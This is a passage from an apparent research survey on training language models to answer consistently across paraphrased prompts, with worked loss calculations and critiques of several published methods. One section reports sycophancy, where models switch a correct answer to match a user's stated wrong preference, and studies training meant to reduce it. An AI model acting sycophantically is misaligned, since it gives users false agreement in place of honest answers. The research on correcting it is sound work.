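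Some evidence suggests that training on varied instructions is not enough. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested five models already trained on large collections of tasks and instructions. They had 36 graduate students write 319 new instructions for the test tasks. Average accuracy was between 2.2 and 5.6 points lower with the new instructions than with instructions from the training collections. This gap didn't close as models of the same family grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. On seven datasets, an 11-billion-parameter model did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. These results show a weakness of training on many instructions, but they don't show that a consistency loss would fix it.

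### Measuring disagreement

A chosen answer is either the same as another or different, which gives training nothing to adjust gradually. Consistency losses therefore usually compare the probabilities behind the answers. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers under two wordings, and let $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ be their average. Then

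$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. It depends on which distribution comes first and can be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in either order and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

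For a question with two options, take $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.6, 0.4)$, so that $M = (0.75, 0.25)$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.75} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.072$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M) = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.75} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.25} \approx 0.054$$

The divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.063 nats.

Now suppose that the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1 under both wordings. Both distributions are $(0.1, 0.9)$, so their average is the same and the divergence is zero. This model gets no penalty even though it is wrong under both wordings, while the model in the first example is penalized even though it is right under both. Any method that rewards agreement therefore needs something else to keep the answers right.

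### Agreement without labels

An early attempt for prompted models did without right answers altogether. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, proposed swarm distillation, in which the model's answer under one template becomes the target for its answer under another. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\sum_y \hat q_i(y \mid x)\,\log p_j(y \mid x)$$

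Here $x$ is an unlabelled question, $i$ and $j$ are randomly chosen templates, $p_j$ is the model's probability for label $y$ under template $j$, and $\hat q_i$ is the model's probability for the same label under template $i$, which each training step treats as fixed. The method is called a "swarm" because every template is sometimes the teacher and sometimes the student.

The loss has a bad solution. A model that gives the same label to every question agrees with itself perfectly. Zhou and colleagues call this collapse and took two precautions against it. They trained with LoRA at rank 1, which leaves the model little room to change. They also stopped training at a point chosen with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance:

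$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

$\bar P$ is the rate at which two random templates give the same label, and $\bar P_e$ is the rate expected if each template picked labels at random in the model's overall proportions. If a model uses two labels equally often and its templates agree on 85% of questions, chance agreement is 50% and $\kappa$ is 0.70. If the model then starts giving one label 95% of the time, agreement might rise to 92%, but chance agreement would rise to 90.5% and $\kappa$ would fall to 0.16.

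Zhou and colleagues applied the method to T0, a model already trained on many prompted tasks, and tested it on eleven datasets with 4 to 15 templates each. They mainly report the accuracy of the combined prediction, which averages the model's probabilities over all templates. For the 3-billion-parameter version, this accuracy rose on nine of the eleven datasets. The largest gain was on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 64.6% to 75.2%. In a control, the model's training for each template used only its own predictions for that template, and accuracy on RTE reached 64.9%, so the gain there seems to come from sharing answers between templates. On COPA, accuracy rose almost as much with the control as with the full method.

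Both precautions were necessary. When Zhou and colleagues updated all the weights and ignored kappa, the model collapsed on almost every dataset, and accuracy on COPA fell from 78% to 54%. Even with both precautions, accuracy on WSC, a pronoun test, fell from 69.2% to 58.3%, because relying on kappa led to a bad stopping point.

Agreement itself improved less than one might expect from a loss designed to increase it. Average kappa rose from 0.384 to 0.440, but kappa fell on three datasets. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) later repeated swarm distillation on the same eleven datasets with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a newer model of similar size. Average agreement between templates fell slightly, from 66.9% to 66.5%.

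The method can also do harm, because the loss pulls the answer probabilities under each template towards their average over all templates for that question. If the right answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 under three templates, the average is about 0.67, so training raises the lowest probability but reduces the other two.

### Agreement alongside known answers

Adding the right answers back removes the incentive to collapse. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, did this for voice assistants, which have to turn a request such as "wake me up at five am this week" into an intent (set an alarm) and slots (a time and a date). They trained on each request together with an altered version, using the loss

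$$L = \lambda_1 L(x, y) + \lambda_2 L(x', y) + \lambda_3 \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(P_t, Q_t)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary loss on the original request $x$ and the altered request $x'$. The third compares the model's probabilities for each output token under the two requests, and the $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term. The method is called PPCL. The altered requests used synonyms, full paraphrases or oronyms, which are words that sound alike. The oronyms imitated errors in speech recognition, so "give me more lite" became "give mi moore lite". Oronyms change the written meaning, so they are closer to typos than to paraphrases.

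Paraphrased prompts can produce outputs of different lengths, so their tokens don't line up. When this happens, Qiang and colleagues average the probabilities over each output before computing the divergence. This averaging ignores the position of each label.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on MASSIVE, a collection of assistant requests, and measured how much each form of training recovered of the performance lost when requests were altered. The averages over the three kinds of alteration show the effect of the consistency term separately from that of the extra data.

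| Training | Loss recovered, intents | Loss recovered, slots |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests plus JS term | 9% | 15% |
| Original and altered requests, no JS term | 46% | 49% |
| The same with about ten times as many altered requests | 58% | 59% |
| PPCL (original and altered requests plus JS term) | 59% | 69% |

The JS term helped when added to the ordinary loss but worked poorly in place of it. With the same data, it added 13 points for intents and 20 for slots, and PPCL did at least as well as training with ten times as many altered requests. The gain ranged from 1 point for intents with oronyms to 38 points for slots with synonyms. Qiang and colleagues tuned the three weights for each dataset, which helps the full method. They expected the method to work on other kinds of task but did not test this.

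It may seem odd that the JS term did so little without the loss on altered requests. In principle, the ordinary loss teaches the right answer for the original request, and the JS term should carry it over to the altered one. A likely reason is that the term pushes weakly where disagreement is worst. For a question with two options, let $q$ be the probability of the right answer under the altered request and $m$ its average over the two requests. The gradient with respect to the logit of the right answer is

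$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JS}}{\partial z_y} = \frac{q(1-q)}{2}\left[\ln\frac{q}{m} - \ln\frac{1-q}{1-m}\right]$$

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 under the original request and 0.01 under the altered one, the gradient of the JS term with respect to the right answer's logit under the altered request is about −0.023. The ordinary loss on the altered request gives −0.99, which is 43 times as large. A larger weight on the JS term would partly make up for this difference, but it would also apply to requests where the model's two answers differ only slightly.

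Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, took a different route to agreement, in two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning with about ten paraphrases of each instruction. In the second, the model responds to the same input under ten different instructions and then grades its own responses. A response gets 0 if it is the wrong kind of answer, 1 if it is the right kind but incorrect, and 2 if it is correct. Each response graded 2 forms a pair with each response that has a lower grade, and training lowers

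$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max\big(0,\; \log p(y_i) - \log p(y_j)\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the grade of response $y_i$. This loss is positive only when the model finds the worse response more likely than the better one. The second stage also includes the ordinary loss on the best response.

Zhao and colleagues measured consistency on 56 tasks outside the training data. GPT-4 judged whether a model's responses to two wordings of the same instruction agreed. For Llama 2 13B, the share of agreeing pairs was 0.715 before fine-tuning, 0.751 after plain fine-tuning, 0.759 after fine-tuning with paraphrases, and 0.810 after the second stage. Across four models, the second stage raised the share by 0.012 to 0.055. It also involved three more passes through the data, so longer training may account for part of the gain.

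Despite its name, consistency alignment rewards correct answers rather than agreement between answers. Its second stage never compares two responses for agreement, and the grading prompt includes the reference answer. The improvement in agreement thus supports the previous section's argument that a model that answers correctly under every wording will also answer consistently. Zhao and colleagues accurately describe the grades as "self-rewards" that need no human preference data, but the method still needs labelled examples and a competent grader. When the original Vicuna-13B did the grading instead of the version from the first stage, the second stage reduced the overlap between the model's responses and the reference answers.

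Sun and colleagues tried to make the model represent equivalent instructions similarly by training only a soft prompt, a set of vectors placed where the vectors for a prompt's words would normally go. Zhao and colleagues later described the soft prompt as converting an altered instruction into an optimal one, while Hejabi and colleagues wrote that it makes the representations of equivalent instructions more similar. The original paper supports the second description, since Sun and colleagues state that they maximise this similarity. The method is therefore related to those that match hidden states directly.

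They did so because accuracy had fallen less for new instructions that the model represented similarly to a familiar one. To measure similarity, they took the model's internal representation just before its answer and found the nearest one produced by a familiar instruction. They report that the soft prompt consistently improved accuracy with new instructions. The correlation alone wouldn't have shown this, because unusual instructions may simply be harder to understand.

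### Pulling other wordings towards the majority

Flip-Flop Consistency, which Hejabi and colleagues proposed in 2025, returns to training without labels but doesn't treat all templates equally. The model answers each question under all $V$ templates. If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the consensus. Otherwise, training skips the question.

The first part of the loss treats the consensus as though it were the right answer and raises its probability under every template. The second part sorts the templates. For each one that led to the consensus, the method computes a margin, the log-probability of the consensus answer minus that of the next most likely option. The templates with the largest margins, between two and seven of them depending on the dataset, form a confident group $T$. All others form the group $S$, which contains both the templates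 that led to a different answer and those that led to the consensus less confidently. The full loss for a question is

$$L = \frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\ell_v \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\{q_t\}_{t \in T}\big) \;+\; \frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_s \,\|\, \bar q_T\big)$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the ordinary loss on the consensus answer under template $v$, $q_v$ denotes the model's token probabilities under that template, and $\bar q_T$ is their average over the confident group. The JS term, extended from two distributions to several, keeps the confident group's predictions close to each other. The last term pulls predictions under the other templates towards those of the confident group, with a weight $w$ that grows with the gap between the groups. If the model confidently gives the same answer under every template, $S$ is empty and the last term drops out. In the earlier example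 with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the third template's probability now moves towards 0.9 instead of all three moving towards 0.67.

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA separately on each of the eleven datasets that Zhou and colleagues used. They measured agreement as the chance that two random templates lead to the same label, and performance with F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. The table shows their results averaged over the datasets.

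| Training | Agreement (%) | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5 | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Consensus answer only | 78.5 | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | 78.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |

Flip-Flop Consistency clearly beats swarm distillation here, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the first part of the loss, which is ordinary fine-tuning on many wordings with a majority vote in place of a known answer. Training on that consensus answer alone gives the same agreement and an F1 score only 0.6 points lower. As with PPCL, the explicit reward for agreement contributes the smaller share of the improvement, and here it adds almost nothing.

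The averages also depend heavily on a few datasets. HellaSwag, where F1 rose from 35.4 to 70.3, and ANLI R1 (the first of ANLI's three rounds) account for more than half of the gain in F1. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, with average gains of 14.2 points in agreement and 8.0 in F1.

Hejabi and colleagues call the method unsupervised. Its loss uses no labels, but they chose when to stop training by F1 on a labelled validation set of up to 1,000 examples, and they picked the method's settings separately for each dataset. For RTE, the validation set was two-thirds the size of the training set. A developer with that many labels could also train on them, and a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels would show whether the majority vote is worth using.

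To test the method on unseen data, they trained Qwen on one dataset and evaluated it on the other ten. They did this for eight training datasets, giving 80 combinations. F1 improved in 74 of them and agreement in 64. Averaged over all 80, F1 rose by 7.6 points and agreement by 7.5. They left out of training the three datasets on which the method had already done badly, so these averages make it look somewhat better than it is. Training on COPA's 300 examples raised F1 on the other datasets by 11.8 points, more than training on any other dataset did. So few examples can't have taught the model much about the other tasks, so training more likely reduced some general habit, such as preferring one label regardless of the question.

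Another test used templates held out of training. On RTE, the model was trained with five templates and tested on the other five. On each round of ANLI, it was trained with five or ten and tested on the last five. F1 and agreement on the held-out templates generally rose with the number of training templates. In the third round of ANLI, performance dipped slightly with ten training templates and recovered with fifteen, but ANLI has only fifteen templates, so that training set must have included the "unseen" ones. All of these templates come from one public collection, written by people for the same datasets.

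### When the majority is wrong

If training towards a majority answer worked perfectly, it would round the model's accuracy on each question to 0% or 100%. Sadrieh's parking-ticket item, which the model gets right under four of seven templates, would become right under all of them, and the item about the engaged couple, right under three, would become wrong under all of them. Average accuracy on the two items would still be 50%, but local variance would fall to zero, with or without the restriction to solvable examples.

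The vote therefore helps overall only if the answer given under most templates is right more often than it is wrong. If each of five templates independently produced the right answer with probability 0.6, the majority would be right 68% of the time, but with a probability of 0.4 it would be right only 32% of the time. In practice the answers aren't independent, because the same model gives all of them. A misconception stored in its weights can produce the same wrong answer under every wording, leaving no disagreement to reveal the error.

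Training on majority answers is most likely to reinforce errors when questions have two options. When there are many options, wrong answers may scatter, leave no majority and drop out of training. With two options and an odd number of templates, there is always a majority. On WiC, which has two options and ten templates, Qwen's answers formed a majority on 99.6% of the validation examples, and the F1 of those majority answers was 1.2. A score this low probably means that the model almost never chose one of the two labels; it doesn't mean that only 1.2% of the answers were right. Training on this consensus raised agreement but lowered F1, so measuring only agreement would have hidden the decline. Qwen's agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The changes were larger for Llama, whose agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

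Training on the majority answer can still improve a model when that answer is often wrong. HellaSwag showed the largest gain of any dataset, although a consensus existed for 68% of its validation examples and had an F1 of only 37.8. Perhaps the wrong consensus answers had little in common, so training mainly reinforced what the right ones shared. The labelled validation set may also have helped by stopping training before the model learned the errors. The accuracy of the vote alone doesn't predict whether the method will work, and checking the result still requires some labelled questions.

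### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

A vote is necessary when no wording is more trustworthy than the others, but sometimes one clearly is. For example, language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. If a model answers a plain question correctly but changes its answer to match a preference the user expresses, its answer to the plain question is more trustworthy.

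Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used this to generate training data. They started with a clean prompt, for instance a multiple-choice question about 2 + 2, and made a second version in which the user favours a wrong option ("I like answer A, but what do you think?"). The model answers the clean prompt, and its answer becomes the target for the version with the cue:

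$$y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\,\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}) \qquad\qquad \min_\theta \; L(x_{\text{cue}}, y)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the weights before training, $\theta$ is the weights during training and $L$ is the usual loss. The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on targets the model wrote itself, with a single pass through the data. The technique, called bias-augmented consistency training, comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. Irpan and colleagues also tried a variant that matches the model's internal activations, and it reduced sycophancy about equally well.

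Unlike swarm distillation, this method fixes the answer to the clean prompt before training begins and trains the model to match it, so the two answers can't drift together towards something worse than both. But if the model gets the clean question wrong, it learns to give the same wrong answer when the user suggests a different one. Irpan and colleagues accept this because they aim to protect the model's existing behaviour, not to add new knowledge.

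Generating fresh target answers with the model about to be trained avoids two problems attributed to fixed datasets, provided that the model already follows the current guidelines. First, guidelines change, and a developer who revises how a model should respond but then trains it on answers written under the old policy teaches the old policy again. Second, models improve, and training on answers from an older, weaker model can make a newer one worse.

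To test the second claim, Irpan and colleagues trained five Google models (four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash) either on the models' own answers or on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the earlier work. They then measured how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, and how accurate it was on the same questions without suggestions. Every model did worse on both measures when trained on the GPT-3.5 Turbo answers, except that the smallest model's resistance was the same either way. Training on the models' own answers reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on the questions without suggestions, and the two 27-billion-parameter models became more accurate by about two standard errors.

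This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers' age, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was also a different and weaker model with its own style. In Raj and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 gained more from GPT-4's data than from its own, which suggests the quality of the source matters most. A model's own answers are a safe default because they are never weaker than the model, but they leave little room for improvement.

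Sycophancy differs from sensitivity to paraphrase in that the cue adds information instead of rewording the question. This makes training pairs easy to build, but because the user in the training data always prefers a wrong option, a model could do well simply by avoiding whatever option the user mentions. Such a model would also score well on the reported resistance rate, which covers questions where the suggestion is wrong. Testing on questions where the user is right would show whether the model has learned to ignore the suggestion or to contradict it.

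## The case for acting on internal representations and gradients

A loss on a model's answers doesn't show why the model answers two equivalent prompts differently. Some researchers think the cause lies inside the network, either in how it represents the two prompts or in how the prompts' gradients change its weights during training.

A model updates each token's hidden state, a vector, at every layer. The final token's vector at the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token, so two wordings that produce nearly the same vector must lead to nearly the same answer. However, different wordings of the same prompt often produce dissimilar vectors. Sadrieh cites a finding by Aissi and colleagues that models group prompts by shared words rather than by meaning.

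The gradient has one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves each weight in the direction that would lower the loss. Each wording of a question has its own gradient. If one wording's gradient would raise a weight and another's would lower it, a step using their average may hardly change that weight.

### Pulling equivalent prompts together

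Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, trained a model to produce similar hidden states for prompts that mean the same and dissimilar ones for prompts that don't. Their method, CoIN, starts from examples that each have an instruction, an input (such as a sentence to classify) and the right answer. An example's positive partner has the same input and answer but words the instruction differently. Its negative partners have the same instruction but a different input and answer, for instance "no" instead of "yes". Negatives from other tasks worked poorly because models already represent different tasks very differently, so the loss soon provided little further training signal.

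If $h$ is the hidden state of the example, $h^+$ that of its positive partner and $h_j^-$ that of a negative one, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(h,\,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

The loss is small when the positive partner is much more similar to the example than the negative partners are. The temperature $\tau$, which Yan and colleagues set to 0.05, determines how large the difference has to be. At that temperature, with a single negative partner, the loss is 0.69 if both partners are equally similar to the example, but only 0.13 if the positive partner's cosine similarity is 0.9 and the negative partner's is 0.8.

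CoIN adds this loss to the ordinary loss $L$ on the answers, with a weight of $L / L_{\text{ctr}}$ that makes the two terms equal in size. The weight may not exceed 1,000. (The printed formula takes the maximum of the two numbers, but the text describes 1,000 as an upper limit, which requires the minimum.)

Yan and colleagues applied CoIN to Alpaca, an early instruction-following version of LLaMA, using 52,000 examples with two wordings each. They compared it with a model fine-tuned on the same data without the contrastive term. They tested both models on ten datasets for tasks seen in training. Each dataset had six new instructions, which were tested in their original form and with four kinds of alteration. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

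| Instructions | Alpaca | Fine-tuning only | CoIN | Gain from contrastive term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Misspelled words | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 |
| Words replaced by similar ones | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 | 4.4 |
| Random string added at the end | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 3.0 |
| Full paraphrases | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.5 |

Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points, although these figures give 2.9. The contrastive term clearly helped with damaged instructions. Misspellings lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 3.6 points compared with the original instructions, but lowered CoIN's by only 1.7.

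The contrastive term did not reduce the drop in accuracy from full paraphrases, which was 1.3 points without it and 1.7 with it. CoIN was therefore more accurate on paraphrases only because it was more accurate in general. This is surprising, because rewording the instruction was the only variation in its training data. Similarly, in a two-dimensional map of the hidden states after CoIN training, misspelled instructions overlapped with the originals, while paraphrases remained some distance away.

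Some of the gain may also come from improved skill at particular tasks. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on judging grammar and by 5.4 on detecting paraphrases, but by less than 2 on sentiment and on inference. Yan and colleagues suggest that learning to group texts by meaning directly helps with paraphrase detection, and it would help even if the instruction never changed.

Another difficulty is that CoIN reads the hidden state at the last token of the whole sequence, which during training includes the answer. An example and its positive partner end in the same answer, while the negative partners end in a different one. The model can therefore reduce the loss by encoding the answer it has just processed, without making its representations of the two instructions any more similar. In actual use, the model has to choose its answer before any such token exists.

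Sadrieh's measurements suggest that this is what happens. The measure is the average cosine similarity between wordings of the same example minus the average between different examples. For Llama3.2-1B trained with CoIN, the difference was 0.78 at the last token of the answer, compared with less than 0.02 for every other training method. At the last token of the prompt, it was only 0.21, slightly below the 0.24 from ordinary fine-tuning on a shuffled mix of wordings.

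Sadrieh then moved the contrastive loss to the last token of the prompt. The difference there rose to 0.61, but the model became neither more accurate nor more robust, and a small Qwen model became less accurate. This is evidence against the theory that poor alignment of hidden states causes the differing answers, because the training changed the alignment without improving robustness. The test covered two small models and one measure of alignment, so it doesn't rule out a cause elsewhere in the hidden states.

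### Training against shifted hidden states

CoIN needs paraphrases, and any that change a question's meaning will damage the training data. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) avoids this problem with Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), which alters the hidden states directly.

The case for acting on internal representations starts with a measurement by Fu and Barez. They ran RobustAlpaca, Cao and colleagues' set of 100 queries with ten paraphrases each, through Llama-2-13b-chat and recorded the hidden state of each prompt's last token halfway through the network. On average, the paraphrase that led to the worst response was further from the original query than two paraphrases of the same query were from each other. Response quality also tended to drop more for queries where this distance was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

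The correlation is modest, and the comparison of distances is flawed because GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases. They may resemble each other in style and lie far from the original whether or not they are harmful. Measuring how far the harmless paraphrases lie from the original would have been a better control.

LAP builds on latent adversarial training, a technique that other researchers developed mainly to make models resist attacks. That technique looks for a small shift of the hidden states that does as much damage as possible to the answer, then trains the model to answer well despite it. LAP reverses the search. Its inner loop looks for the largest shift $\delta$ that leaves the loss on the reference answer almost unchanged:

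$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon$$

$J_0$ is the loss on the reference answer without the shift, $J_\delta$ is the loss with it, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The limit on the loss is meant to preserve the query's meaning, since a good paraphrase shouldn't make the right answer much less likely. LAP therefore searches for paraphrases that are distant from the original query rather than directly for harmful ones, relying on the observation that distant paraphrases tend to be harmful.

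To enforce the limit, Fu and Barez use the Lagrangian method, which turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta, \lambda) = -\lVert \delta \rVert + \lambda\,\big(|J_\delta - J_0| - \epsilon\big)$$

The inner loop alternates between changing $\delta$ to lower this expression, which favours a larger shift as long as the penalty stays small, and adjusting $\lambda$ depending on whether the added loss exceeds $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a shift that adds 0.2 to the loss exceeds the limit by 0.15, so $\lambda$ grows and the next update gives more weight to reducing the loss. If a shift adds only 0.01, $\lambda$ shrinks and the shift can grow more freely.

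The outer loop freezes the shift and trains the model to give the reference answer with the shift applied. Fu and Barez's algorithm randomly assigns each query either to both loops or to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on good responses to a general set of queries, then tested them on RobustAlpaca. Like Cao and colleagues, they measured win rates against GPT-4, but they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The worst-case figure again counts only the worst wording of each query. All figures are percentages.

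| Model | Worst case, SFT | Worst case, LAP | Worst case, best other method | Average, SFT | Average, LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.44 | 1.99 | 3.09 | 15.39 | 15.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 1.59 | 1.85 | 12.62 | 14.05 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.04 | 4.01 | 2.50 | 13.24 | 14.08 |

LAP raised the worst-case win rate by roughly 0.5 to 4 points compared with SFT, but at least one other method did better than LAP on each of the first two models. A version of Zhou and colleagues' consistency training did better on Llama-3-8B, and a method that generates several drafts and picks one, without changing the weights, did better on Mistral-7B.

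The gains also amount to very few queries. The largest, 3.97 points, comes from a test with only 40 queries, so each query counts for 2.5 points. That gain is equivalent to the worst response to 1.6 queries going from a certain loss to a certain win. The gains on the other two models, which were tested on all 100 queries, correspond to 0.6 and 1.6 queries.

In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8B, LAP's worst-case win rate was 4.98 instead of 1.99. That difference is more than five times LAP's advantage over SFT on the model, so the advantage could easily be noise. The best evidence that the limit on the loss helps comes from the same experiment, where the worst-case win rate was only 1.56 without it, but this improvement could also be noise.

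LAP may improve average performance more than worst-case performance. Fu and Barez trained one Llama-3-8B model with LAP and another with SFT, then trained both on pairs of better and worse responses. The LAP model reached an average win rate of 31.53, compared with 24.61 for the SFT model, but the two models' worst-case win rates were nearly the same, at 5.12 and 4.83.

### Whether a shift corresponds to a real paraphrase

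Fu and Barez describe the shift as a "continuous paraphrase". Shifts can vary continuously, but there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so almost no shift will exactly match one caused by a real prompt. For LAP to work as its name suggests, its shifts should at least resemble those that paraphrases cause.

The shifts LAP learns seem far too small to match the distances between wordings. In Llama-2-13b-chat, those distances ranged from about 10 to 35. The shifts LAP learned on Llama-3-8B stayed below 0.35 on average, roughly a thirtieth of the smallest distance. Hidden states can differ in scale between models and layers, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in scale would have to be very large to explain the gap.

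The shifts were still growing after eight steps of the inner loop, so more steps would probably have produced larger ones. The limit on the loss doesn't appear to have kept them small, since they grew at about the same rate under a strict limit as under a loose one, and $\lambda$ hardly moved from 0.1.

A larger shift could still point in the wrong direction. Xie and colleagues found that different types of rewrite move a prompt's embedding in very different directions, so a shift of realistic size need not resemble any of them. The limit on the loss does little to prevent this, because it restricts how unlikely the right answer can become, not how much the question's meaning can change. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is home to the Louvre?" have the same answer, so a shift from one to the other could satisfy the limit even though the questions differ in meaning. A faithful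 paraphrase would violate the limit if it made the right answer much less likely, and the worst paraphrases, which LAP is meant to protect against, are the most likely to do this.

LAP could still work, since training with small disturbances can make a model less sensitive to many kinds of small changes, including some that paraphrases cause. If that is why it works, random shifts of the same size might work as well, and comparing the two would show whether the search adds anything. Measuring the angle between learned shifts and those from real paraphrases, in the same model and layer, would show more directly whether they resemble each other.

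### How much the gradients of different wordings conflict

Sadrieh looks for the problem in the gradients instead. Ordinary training on many wordings averages their gradients, which loses information about where they differ. To measure how much they differ, Sadrieh trained Llama3.2-1B with all wordings of an example in the same batch and computed a separate gradient for each.

On 57% of the weights, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions. Averaging also lost 19.7% of the gradients' magnitude, measured as

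$$\text{cancellation} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \bar g \rVert}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k} \lVert g_l \rVert}$$

where $g_l$ is the gradient of wording $l$, $\bar g$ is the average gradient and $k$ is the number of wordings.

The wordings conflict less than the 57% figure suggests. If the signs were random, five wordings would disagree on 94% of the weights, so these wordings agreed far more than chance would produce. The figure also counts weights with negligible gradients the same as those with large ones. The full gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.543 between pairs. Even the least similar pair had a positive cosine, averaging 0.294.

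The lost magnitude is largely another expression of that cosine. If $k$ gradients have the same length and every pair has cosine $c$, then

$$\text{cancellation} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)c}{k}}$$

For five wordings and a cosine of 0.543, this gives 20%, almost exactly what Sadrieh measured.

It is less clear whether this shrinkage does any harm. Averaging is supposed to cancel what is specific to one wording and keep what all wordings share. The plain average is also, by definition, the gradient of the average loss. AdamW, which Sadrieh used to update the weights, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a uniform shrinkage of a fifth would hardly slow training. It would help to measure how strongly gradients conflict between different questions in the same wording. If they conflict as much as gradients from rewordings of the same question, the disagreement has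 little to do with rewording.

The conflict was strongest in the early layers. In the attention part of Llama3.2-1B, the share of weights for which different wordings produced opposing gradients fell from 71% in the first layer to 58% in the last. Sadrieh suggests that later layers depend less on the surface form of a prompt, which would link the gradients to the theory about hidden states.

### Trimming, electing a sign and merging

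Older methods for training on several tasks remove the conflicting part of two gradients when their cosine similarity is negative. They would remove almost nothing here, because gradients from different wordings have positive cosine similarity. Sadrieh therefore adapted TIES and DARE, two methods for merging separately fine-tuned models that resolve conflicts one weight at a time. The adapted versions, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, apply these methods to the gradients from different wordings.

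Prompt-TIES replaces the plain average in every training step. For each wording, it first sets the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero, which is the trimming. It then gives each weight a sign, that of the sum of its remaining gradients. Finally, it averages only the gradients that have the elected sign:

$$\gamma = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{l} \hat g_l\Big) \qquad\qquad g_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{l \in A} \hat g_l \qquad\qquad A = \{\,l : \operatorname{sgn}(\hat g_l) = \gamma\,\}$$

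Here $\hat g_l$ is the trimmed gradient for one weight, computed on wording $l$, and $\gamma$ is the elected sign. The method must keep a separate gradient for each wording in memory, whereas ordinary training keeps only their sum.

Suppose that three wordings have gradients of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6 on a weight, all large enough to survive trimming. Their sum is +0.2, so the elected sign is positive. Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.6 and averages the other two:

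$$\text{plain mean} = \frac{0.5 + 0.3 - 0.6}{3} \approx 0.07 \qquad\qquad \text{merged value} = \frac{0.5 + 0.3}{2} = 0.4$$

The merged gradient is six times as large as the plain mean but has the same sign. Without trimming, the signs always match, because the sum and the mean of the same numbers share a sign. Merging therefore increases the gradient on disputed weights relative to undisputed ones, where it leaves the average unchanged.

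To a first approximation, the change to this weight raises the third wording's loss six times as much as the plain mean would. The third wording may be in the majority on other weights and benefit there, but the method does not guarantee that.

Sign election can also be unstable. If the third gradient were −0.9 instead of −0.6, the plain mean would barely change, from 0.07 to −0.03, but the merged value would drop from 0.4 to −0.9. Trimming can also flip the sign. If it removed the +0.3, the remaining +0.5 and −0.6 would have a negative sum, so the merged value would be −0.6.

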